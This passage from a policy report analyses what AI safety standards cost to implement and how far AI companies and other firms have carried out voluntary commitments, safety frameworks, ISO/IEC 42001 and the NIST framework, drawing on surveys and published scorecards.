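Voluntary adopters pay for certification only if they want a certificate, and using the NIST framework doesn't require an outside auditor. They can also start with their riskiest system and leave the rest until the next year, whereas a company under the AI Act must finish the required work before it sells a high-risk product. Renda and colleagues did not estimate the value of sales lost while a company waits for approval, a delay that voluntary adopters usually don't face.

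In some ways, voluntary standards are more expensive to implement than the AI Act. The Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems, but an organisation may apply ISO/IEC 42001 to all its AI work. Vague standards also take more hours to implement. The EU has had a similar problem with the Act. According to the preamble to a 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, late technical standards and late arrangements for assessment have added to the burden on companies.

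The estimates also price full implementation, and a voluntary adopter can stop well short of that.

### California's estimates and the AEI exercise

*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for California's privacy regulator, estimates the cost of a narrower set of duties, also in hours. The regulator's rules require certain businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data. Businesses must also tell people when software makes significant decisions about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan.

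For risk assessments, they allowed 120 hours in the first year, based on conversations with people in the industry. At an average wage of $56.40 an hour for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per business. For automated decisions, they allowed 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, or $21,874 to $32,810. The evidence for this range was weaker. They assumed four to six hours a day for 60 working days, based on their own understanding of the rules and what experts had told them about other parts of the package. They expected each later year to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

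The 120 hours are the better guide to how long a voluntary standard takes to implement, since most standards include some form of risk assessment. Much of the work on automated decisions, by contrast, is adding notices and opt-outs to systems that businesses had already built for other privacy rights.

The regulator later cut its forecast for the whole package from $9.725 billion over ten years to $4.835 billion because it had narrowed the rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains, for example, that the rules no longer cover automated tools whose use includes human involvement, and that businesses do not have to document how each safeguard addresses a harm.

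The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a typical business would pay between $6,058 and $65,312 at first and then $20,431 a year. These amounts include cybersecurity audits, which made up more than half of the first-year cost in the 2024 forecast, so they don't measure the cost of AI safety. They do show how much recurring costs matter, since over ten years these would total at least three times the initial cost for a typical business. A small business would pay $16,377 a year, 80% of the typical amount, although its revenue is probably far less than 80% of the typical business's.

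Rinehart (2025) checked the official estimates of compliance hours by asking three language models to act as compliance officers at a company that had to follow the rules. He wrote the paper, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank.

| Hours per business | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
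| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |

Rinehart concluded that the models consistently predicted higher costs than the officials. All three did so for later years, but ChatGPT's first-year range for automated decisions lies mostly below the official range. The models had no timesheets to work from and may have repeated what consultants write online. They were also trained on much of the same text, so agreement between Claude and Grok is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. Rinehart called all of the estimates "heroic" and the models' answers a gut check.

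Still, he was probably right to doubt the official figures for later years. A business has to update its risk assessment within 45 days of a material change. If it made four such changes a year, the official estimate would allow 4.5 to 9 hours for each update. That might be enough time to correct a form, but it is hardly enough to retest a system and discuss the results.

### Certificates and frontier models

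Good independent figures for the cost of ISO/IEC 42001 certification are hard to find. Most available figures come from companies that sell certificates, software or advice. Cobbaert's estimate for medical device companies is a rough substitute, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a management system, but medical devices face stricter rules than most AI products. He estimates that a company of 100 people would pay €80,100 to €160,100 to set up the system and €32,550 to €65,100 for the first audit. A company already certified for quality or information security could reuse many of its procedures and would pay less.

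Outside reviewers may also charge more than the €300 to €400 an hour that Renda and colleagues assumed. The certification company BSI (2025) lists five hours of support for AI Act assessments at €2,720, or €544 an hour. The comparison is loose because this price is for support, not for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

Renda and colleagues allowed about 30 hours of outside security testing for their €170,000 system, roughly a day's work for four testers. Frontier models require a different kind of work. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, gives one of the few public estimates for general-purpose models. It covers internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system under an early draft of the AI Act. To be cautious, it assumes San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months on each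 model, and a second outside evaluation because the model failed the first. The estimated total is between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital cost of building the model.

If this estimate is roughly right, a company that can pay for a frontier model can pay for this work. Finding the people is harder, because the work takes 15 person-months of skilled labor. Even with five people it would take three months, and the company may want to launch the model sooner. The estimate dates from December 2023 and covers a single model. A developer that released four versions a year and tested each thoroughly would have to repeat much of the work.

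The cost of computing depends mainly on how many times the developer runs each test and how long each run lasts. Suppose a developer tests four versions of a model on 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each, for a total of 8,000 runs. At a hypothetical price of $10 a run, the tests cost $80,000. At $100 a run, for tasks that take the model hours, they cost $800,000. Expert testers and specialists who read through the results cost extra.

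Reporting takes time as well. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. Officials expected this to take a combined 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, which Rinehart calculates as 333 hours each. Several industry groups called the official estimate far too low. Rinehart also used chatbots to estimate the hours for the first year, and got 280 from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

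### Company size and the number of systems

Suppose a standard takes 1,000 hours of staff time to implement, at €80 an hour. The €80,000 cost is 8% of revenue for a company with annual turnover of €1 million and 0.008% for one with €1 billion. It could equal the smaller company's entire profit. If the larger company signed the standard but didn't implement it, cost would be an unlikely reason, although the company might still lack the right specialists.

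The European estimates show a milder version of the same effect. Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs is fixed and the other half rises with the number of staff, so a company of 50 people pays about four-fifths as much as a company of 100. Only €13,000 to €37,500 of the one-off costs is specific to each product, so a company that certified ten similar products would pay roughly €31,000 to €67,000 for each, compared with €193,000 to €330,050 for a single one.

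The gap between small and large companies narrows if the cost grows with the number of systems. Suppose the standard takes 1,000 hours per organisation plus 200 hours per system. The small company has one system, so it needs 1,200 hours and spends €96,000, or 9.6% of turnover. The large company has 500 systems, so it needs 101,000 hours and spends about €8.1 million, or 0.8% of turnover. The small company's share of turnover is then about 12 times the large company's, down from 1,000 times.

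The large company would need more than 50 people working full-time for a year to complete the 101,000 hours of work. It also has to find all 500 systems, some of which departments may have bought without reporting them. Even a well-funded multinational can therefore take years to implement a standard that a start-up with one product could implement in months.

The calendar time a project takes differs from the hours of work it requires. California's regulator gave businesses until the end of 2027, about two years, to complete their first risk assessments, which its economists had estimated at 120 hours of work. Much of the delay in a project like this comes from waiting for a supplier to answer questions, a committee to meet, or an auditor to be available.

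### Why the estimates are unreliable

Working out what a standard costs requires an estimate of what the organisation would have spent without it. A careful company tests its software anyway, so it is hard to say how much of that testing to count as a cost of the standard. Even surveys of past spending differ widely. Renda and colleagues collected surveys of what smaller companies spent on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In one, about half had spent between €1,000 and €50,000. In another, 74% had spent more than $100,000.

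AI rules are too recent to provide much data on past spending. California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the section on automated decisions. Official forecasts in other fields have sometimes had large errors. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that one federal estimate of paperwork was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

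Estimates of compliance costs can depend more on the method than on the facts about the company. Intellera (2022), a consultancy, made four estimates of what the AI Act would cost one small or medium-sized provider, ranging from €229,444 with 2.02 full-time staff to €3,977,779 with 70.6. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the highest estimate treats compliance as a fixed share of the AI's value, while the lowest assumes that the company uses publicly supported shared services.

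Many of the estimates also come from organisations with a stake in the result. CalChamber (2024), which represents California businesses, called the state's forecast too low. The criticism has merit, because the forecast counts only wages and contractors, not the effects of customers or businesses changing their behaviour. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article opposing the AI Act, cites a German AI Association study that puts the cost of the European rules at €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification. Regulators have a reason to make their rules look affordable.

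Nearly all these forecasts assume that people do the work by hand. AI tools can now draft documentation, fill in questionnaires and summarise logs, so the forecast hours for those tasks are probably too high for 2026. Marino and Lane expect that software will eventually check and repair AI systems by itself, but they describe some of the requirements as unsolved, such as verifying a supplier's claims about its data without seeing the data. AI will save less time on interviewing users and debating whether a risk is acceptable. Cheap AI also encourages organisations to adopt more systems, each of which needs an inventory entry, a risk assessment and someone to monitor it.

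## How much of what they adopted have the leading AI developers carried out?

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could easily pay what most AI safety standards are likely to cost them, so any failure to carry out a commitment needs an explanation other than cost. Most of the evidence stays inside the companies, so researchers have had to rely mostly on published documents. Some have scored what the companies disclosed about their conduct, and others have scored what the companies promised in writing.

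### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

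*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scoring took a good deal of judgement. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording. For example, "protecting children" could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring how young children use chatbots.

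The 16 companies earned 54% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, at the time. The other ten companies averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Anthropic was the only company to mention a programme against insider threats. Only Google and Inflection, a small American developer, gave enough evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, for example by including safety assessments in launch preparations.

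A zero for security is hard to interpret because the company may have weak security, good security that it keeps private to avoid helping thieves, or few models of its own to protect. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could say nothing about its security without breaking any of them. But some disclosure is evidently possible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three security points.

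Rewards for finding flaws are better evidence, because a company has to publicise a reward for it to attract reports. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average score was 34%. Salesforce had a reward scheme but had not specified that it covered its AI systems. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the zeros, so these companies probably either had no such scheme for AI or had not described it properly.

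Some commitments did not suit the companies that made them, which could raise or lower their scores. Eight of the 16 companies developed no models that produce sound or pictures, but Wang and colleagues still gave them full marks for labelling such content, which was worth four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points. A company with few models of its own could lose all three points for protecting model weights. The totals for companies such as Palantir and Salesforce are therefore a poor measure of their effort.

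The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they have done about a commitment within six months of making it. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments next to its actions, which any of the other companies could also afford to make.

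### Who published a Seoul framework

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because they came with a deadline. The signatories, eventually 20 in all, were to publish their frontier safety frameworks by the AI summit in France in February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 published frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was a draft, which the company finalised in August 2025. Nvidia published the twelfth framework. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before it promised at the Seoul summit to have one.

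The other eight signatories did not publish the frameworks they had promised, and Zhang and colleagues give the same count. Six had published no framework when METR updated its list: the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu; France's Mistral; the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi; and Inflection. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document was a plan for severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

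Lack of capacity is a weak explanation for most of these cases. Magic, a start-up, published a framework, and IBM and Samsung have many times its staff. Developers that do not know where to begin can also copy from the two drafts on METR's *Published company policies* page, one of which is for developers below the frontier. METR also invites frontier laboratories exploring such policies to get in touch.

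For IBM and Samsung, the more likely explanation seems to be that the commitment doesn't suit their products. A plan to stop a model from helping to make biological weapons has little to do with the AI in a phone. That is a good reason not to write such a plan, but it applied equally to signing the commitment.

Mistral, which came last in the *AI Safety Index*, made a similar argument to the news agency AFP, saying that the index did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify, and some of the index's questions do suit closed products better. But an open model cannot be recalled once people have copied it, so its developer has more need to decide beforehand which models are too dangerous to release. Meta published its framework while it was giving away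 its Llama models.

### What the frameworks promise

A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared all 12 published frameworks with risk management standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for not mentioning the subject to 100% for dealing with it as well as possible. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

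These percentages do not show how many promises the companies kept. A company that wrote a detailed document and ignored it would score higher than one with good practices and a short document. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The scores also do not show whether the promised measures are any good. A company gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that no model would reach it in time.

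The scores are also low because the researchers chose demanding criteria, which describe older and more experienced industries. To find out what AI companies could promise now, they combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion into one imaginary company. It would have Amazon's security measures, OpenAI's safety advisory group and G42's risk committee, among other things, and would score 54%, three times the median.

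| Part of the framework | Median | Best of all companies combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance: who decides, who checks | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: thresholds and measurements | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is widest for governance. Only G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, described a proper risk committee of senior managers. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for its safety policy. Seven of the 12 frameworks contained nothing about internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while the methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. The wide gap in governance therefore looks like a sign that companies do not want such controls.

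The medians in the table are all between 16% and 21%, so the typical company does about as badly in every area. The governance gap is wide because a few companies did unusually well, each on a different point. The medians are stronger evidence than this gap that ability is not the main limit. If it were, the typical company should have done better on governance, where it had examples to copy, than on problems that nobody has solved.

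Incomplete disclosure could explain some of this. Google and Amazon have internal auditors for their finances, who may also review AI without the frameworks mentioning it. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they could not give credit for controls described elsewhere.

G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) and Microsoft (18%). The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework, so they were partly marking its work. If the score is fair, it suggests that a company can improve its framework by asking for help, and that Google and Microsoft could have done so too. A better framework does not mean that G42 tests its models better than Google does.

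The 34% for Anthropic applies to its May 2025 policy. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and has since revised the new one four times, up to version 3.4, according to METR's page.

### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* has the most recent scores, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute collected information on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the December 2025 edition, Meta has risen from a D, while OpenAI has fallen from a C+ and xAI from a D.

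The dashes in this table mark companies that the researchers did not score.

| Company | Disclosed conduct to end of 2024, Wang and colleagues | Framework as of 2025, Stelling and colleagues | Safety Index, June 2026, out of 4.3, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
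| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| IBM | 53% | None published | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| Inflection | 37% | None published | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 0.65 |
| Magic | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – |
| Z.ai | – | None published | 0.88 |
| Mistral | – | None published | 0.33 |

The first two columns measure different things against different bars, so they do not show that Anthropic did 80% of what it promised in 2023 and only 34% of what it promised later. The order of the companies is more informative, with OpenAI and Anthropic leading in all three columns and Cohere near the bottom of both that include it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence when it assembled material on the frameworks. SaferAI has also kept updating its online ratings, most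 recently in July 2026.

The index combines conduct, promises and openness in a single grade. Its indicators include whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The endorsement reflects a company's opinions more than its practices. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much these indicators affected the results. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not this one, and its grade fell to an F. This could mean that its safety work got worse or that the experts had less information. The institute concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

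Some of the index's findings are more useful than its grades because they concern what companies actually did. None of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something harmful, although a company could have run one and kept it secret. Almost none had a truly independent outsider review its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely.

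The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally stop development if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully.

### Could not, would not, or did not say

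Money explains few of the differences between companies' scores. Apple, one of the richest companies, earned four of the 30 points for the White House commitments, while Anthropic, a much smaller company, earned 24. Apple signed a year after Anthropic and only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, which may account for some of the difference. But Nvidia and IBM had 15 months and earned only about half of the points.

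Specialist knowledge explains the differences better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all trained leading models and had people who studied their dangers. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The Forum's guidance may have helped them, but a group open only to frontier developers would probably have scored well anyway. Membership also raised scores directly, because seven companies got credit for belonging to a group that shares information about risks, mostly because they belonged to the Forum. That credit accounts for about three percentage points of the 34-point difference.

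Companies that signed the White House commitments first, in July 2023, also scored higher, averaging 69% against 45% for those that signed two months later. The first group consisted of Inflection and the six companies that later became members of the Forum. Having more time probably doesn't explain the difference, since Inflection had the same extra time and scored only 37%, less than the second group's average. Wang and colleagues think the commitments suited the first group's business better.

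Amazon is a good example of how existing knowledge helps. It scored 18% for its framework as a whole but 74% for security measures, the best of the 12. Meta, a company of similar means, scored 10% for security measures. Amazon's framework covers these measures in nearly three pages and names particular encryption standards. Amazon runs the world's largest cloud computing business and has had to protect customers' data for years, so it could describe work it already knew how to do. Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict this.

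Smaller developers tend to have weaker frameworks. Cohere, Naver and Magic took the last three places, with scores of 8% to 11%. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with their enormous resources, scored only about ten percentage points higher, at 18% to 20%. Capacity seems to matter less for writing a framework than for the work that Wang and colleagues scored, which is reasonable, because making a promise takes less effort than keeping it. Some of Cohere's omissions were also deliberate. It left nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI out of its framework, saying that research on those dangers is immature, though other companies disagree.

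Requirements that need almost no staff help distinguish unwillingness from inability. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though such a promise requires no biologists or computing power. A company that refuses to make it probably wants to control what the public reads. It may have a respectable reason, such as keeping instructions for an attack out of print, but it could have made the promise with an exception for such instructions.

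Testing schedules are a less clear case. Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, and scored 90% on that criterion despite its low total. Seven companies scored 10% or less. Writing down a schedule takes as little effort as promising not to interfere, but keeping to it requires testers, and an honest company without enough of them might prefer to promise nothing. Such a shortage might last at a smaller company but is very unlikely to last at Google.

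Companies also have legal reasons to stay vague. California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a company's lawyer might well replace "we will" with "we may". Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores to such wording, although they accept that some flexibility may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain. A company can therefore score low without lacking staff or interest in safety, and an outsider would find this hard to recognise.

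Changes to a company's promises over time are more revealing, because the company once thought it could keep them. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. xAI may have had a technical reason to drop them, but it is unlikely to have lacked the ability to write them, since it had already done so in the draft.

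Unwillingness explains the weakened pledges to pause even better. A company can stop training a model without hiring more experts, but its executives must accept losing revenue and their lead over competitors. They may sincerely believe that pausing alone would only help a less careful company overtake them. That argument is serious and could be right, but it is a reason for choosing not to pause, and giving the safety team more money would not remove it.

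A developer can also do more than it has promised. NDTV reports that in early April 2026, two months after Anthropic had weakened its policy, the company released its model Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Anyone who looked only at Anthropic's written commitments would have seen the weaker policy but not this restraint. The restricted release shows that the company could hold back a finished product without a binding promise to do so, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic would do the same if it had more to lose.

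A company may also keep its commitments because they require little. Late in 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded how far companies had implemented their Seoul frameworks, relying partly on the companies' own answers. Anthropic and xAI reported that most of the measures were working. OpenAI was still implementing its framework, and the extent was unclear for Google DeepMind and Meta. But xAI's framework had scored 5% for safeguards and monitoring, the lowest of the 12, so xAI had much less to implement. In 2026 the institute's experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

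A company's documents can also make a safety group seem to have more authority than it does. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends what to do about them. The experts behind the 2026 index objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group. Both judgements are fair, since the group has a clear job but can only advise. The experts could not tell whether anyone at Google DeepMind except the executives could stop a release.

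A few requirements seem to be too hard for any of the companies. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. The median score was 6% for measures that would give confidence that a company could keep control of a highly capable model, and most frameworks described research that the company hoped to do. The companies range from a start-up to some of the largest corporations in the world and have very different attitudes to safety, so the most likely reason they all did badly is that nobody yet knows how to do this work. If so, a company could hire more people to look for a solution, but could not buy one from a consultant or copy one from a competitor.

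## How far have other companies got with the general standards?

Most companies that use AI buy it from someone else, so they will never have to show that they can keep control of a highly capable model. They face more ordinary problems, such as checking whether the software that ranks job applicants treats older people fairly, and deciding who can switch it off if it doesn't. The two general standards they use most for this are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Both consist largely of things that organisations have long known how to do, like naming a responsible person and keeping records, so a lack of scientific knowledge is a weaker excuse for these companies than for frontier developers.

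### What the NIST framework involves

NIST's framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which contain 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes something an organisation should have in place. Suppose a recruitment agency with 200 staff buys a tool that ranks job applicants. Under "govern", its managers decide who is responsible for the tool, how much risk they will accept and what training the recruiters need. Under "map", they write down what the tool is for, whom it affects and what they know about the supplier's model. Under "measure", they choose tests and run them, for example by comparing how the tool ranks men and women with similar CVs. Under "manage", they act on the results, perhaps by having a recruiter check every rejection, asking the supplier for a fix or dropping the tool.

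The framework has no pass mark, so the agency has to decide how big a difference between men and women is too big. Two agencies could follow the framework equally carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same tool. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, points out that the framework also has no official certificate comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001.

NIST doesn't set a timetable either. In a sensible first year, the agency would list all its AI systems, give each one an owner and apply all four functions to the riskiest ones. But a company that applied a few subcategories to one chatbot could truthfully say it uses the NIST framework.

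### What ISO/IEC 42001 involves

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves less room for choice. To be certified, an organisation has to meet all the requirements in the main part of the standard, which include an AI policy, objectives, competent staff, and separate procedures for assessing risks and for assessing how each AI system affects people. An annex lists 38 controls, covering matters such as data quality, information for users and relations with suppliers. The organisation decides which controls apply and explains every exclusion in a document called the Statement of Applicability. Auditors work through this document, according to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026). Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, sells checks on suppliers' AI certificates, so it has an interest in finding problems with them.

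The recruitment agency would first decide which parts of its business the management system covers. It would then write the policy, assess the risks and the effects on applicants, choose its controls and start using them. Before inviting an outside auditor, it would have to audit itself and have its senior managers review the results. This takes months even for a small organisation, because the auditor will want to see records of the procedures in use. The outside audit has two stages, first of the documents and then of how well the organisation follows them. KPMG (2025), a consultancy, lists further surveillance audits in later years. Private certification bodies carry out the audits rather than ISO itself, and ISO (2025) has published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with requirements for these bodies.

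*Cyber security e AI* (Savini, 2026), a presentation by a manager at the certification company DNV, reports that companies tend to have similar problems. In the first stage, many have treated AI risks like the risks in ISO/IEC 27001, the much older standard for information security. That standard protects the organisation's own information, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to protect the people affected by the organisation's AI. An agency that copied its security risks into the new system would have considered the theft of CVs, but perhaps not the chance that the tool wrongly rejects a good applicant. In the second stage, companies often fail to link risks to the phases of an AI system's life or to choose measurements for checking that the system works.

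These are problems of skill, and they complicate the theory of absorptive capacity. Experience with a related standard gives a company useful routines for documents and audits, but it can also lead staff to look for the wrong risks. Savini gives no figures for how common each mistake is. As a certifier, she also sees only the companies that reached an audit, so her account leaves out those that gave up earlier.

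ISO/IEC 42001 is also hard to use on its own. Savini names 12 standards that auditors need in order to understand it properly, covering subjects such as risk management, data quality and bias. ISO/IEC 42006 refers to six of them for certification. A multinational can give this reading to a specialist, while at the recruitment agency it would probably go to whoever already handles data protection.

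A company that started with the NIST framework can reuse some of that work for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST publishes a table that matches the framework's 72 subcategories to parts of the standard. Tesseract Academy counted 281 matches in the table, 202 to guidance and 79 to mandatory clauses. None points directly to the 38 controls that the company has to include or exclude in its Statement of Applicability. The guidance is numbered like the controls, so an expert can usually match the two easily, but a beginner might not realise that this step is needed.

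### How many companies use them

A claim circulates online that 40 to 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use the NIST framework. No survey with a stated sample and question appears to support it, so it is best ignored. Use would be hard to measure even with a proper survey, because there is no register of users and "using" the framework can mean anything from reading it to applying all 72 subcategories.

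Certificates are easier to count. ISO's annual survey of certificates included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition, according to *ISO Survey 2025* by Global ACI, an international association of the accreditation bodies that check certifiers. The survey found more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards it covers. The three most widely certified standards, for quality, environmental management and workplace safety, account for about 2.95 million of these, leaving roughly 330,000 for all the others, including ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001.

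These totals put a rough ceiling on the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a summary of the previous edition, gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and about 271,000 for all the standards outside the top three. Unless the number of certificates for some of those standards fell, ISO/IEC 42001 cannot have had more than about 70,000 a year later, and much of that figure is probably growth in the older standards.

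The real number is probably far lower. Savini reports that DNV, a large international certifier, had issued only 46 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates worldwide by 23 June 2026, six of them in Italy. If that were just 1% of the world total, there would be 4,600 certificates, about a twentieth of the 2024 figure for ISO/IEC 27001. DNV's share could be even smaller, particularly if Chinese certifiers have issued many certificates, so this is only a guess at the scale. For comparison, EVS, Estonia's national standards body, reports that 20% of enterprises in the EU used AI in 2025, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of companies.

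Next year's survey may show a large rise, which readers should treat with caution. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, the number of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates doubled, from 47,291 to 96,709, and the number of workplace safety certificates almost tripled. This is more likely because more certifiers reported their numbers than because so many companies became certified within a year. Certifiers took part voluntarily in the 2021 edition, and *L'indagine ISO sulle certificazioni*, a report by Italy's standards body, UNI, warns that varying participation can affect the results. Since then, a rule from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) has led certifiers to upload over 2.5 million certificates to its CertSearch database (Johnston, 2025, *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*). GlobalSTD cites that database as the source of its 2024 figures, although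 IAF CertSearch's *Market Intelligence* page describes the survey as a separate collection of data.

The number of certificates can understate how many companies do the work. The United States had only 4,260 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates in 2024, but many technology companies there show their customers a different kind of security audit instead. A company can also follow ISO/IEC 42001 without paying for an audit. BSI, which sells the certificates, reports that 26% of the people it surveyed said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. "Taking steps" could mean anything from having just bought a copy of the standard to being almost ready for an audit.

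### What large companies report

Surveys of practice can cover companies with no certificate. For the most detailed one, researchers at Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture questioned senior executives at 1,000 organisations worldwide in February and March 2024 (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible AI in the Global Context*). All the organisations had annual revenue of about $500 million or more. The researchers did not ask about the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 by name, but their questions covered much the same work.

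Each company received two scores from 0 to 100. The organisational score measured policies and structures, such as rules for buying AI or a procedure for assessing risks. The operational score measured whether safeguards were working in the company's AI systems, such as tests for bias or defences against attacks. Most companies reached the fourth of five levels on the organisational score, and 9% reached the fifth. Only 0.8% reached the fifth level on the operational score, and no company reached it on both.

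Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies may look better prepared than they are. They are probably right, but their scoring exaggerates the gap. Companies got partial credit for policies and structures, so one at the fourth level on every question would score 75. Each safeguard earned 100 points if it was fully in operation and nothing otherwise. A company that had extended every safeguard to three-quarters of its AI systems would therefore score zero for safeguards if it answered honestly.

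The average operational score, about 35, is more informative than the 0.8%. Each safeguard counted as either 100 or zero, so the average company had about a third of the relevant safeguards fully working, while 7% of companies had none. All the companies scored had identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years, so they were probably more interested in the subject than large companies in general.

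For the operational score, the researchers asked only about safeguards for risks that the company itself considered relevant. A company that recognised eight risks therefore had many more safeguards to put in place than a less thoughtful competitor that recognised only two. Companies that named more risks did score lower on average. They may have been more exposed, but some may just have been more aware of their problems.

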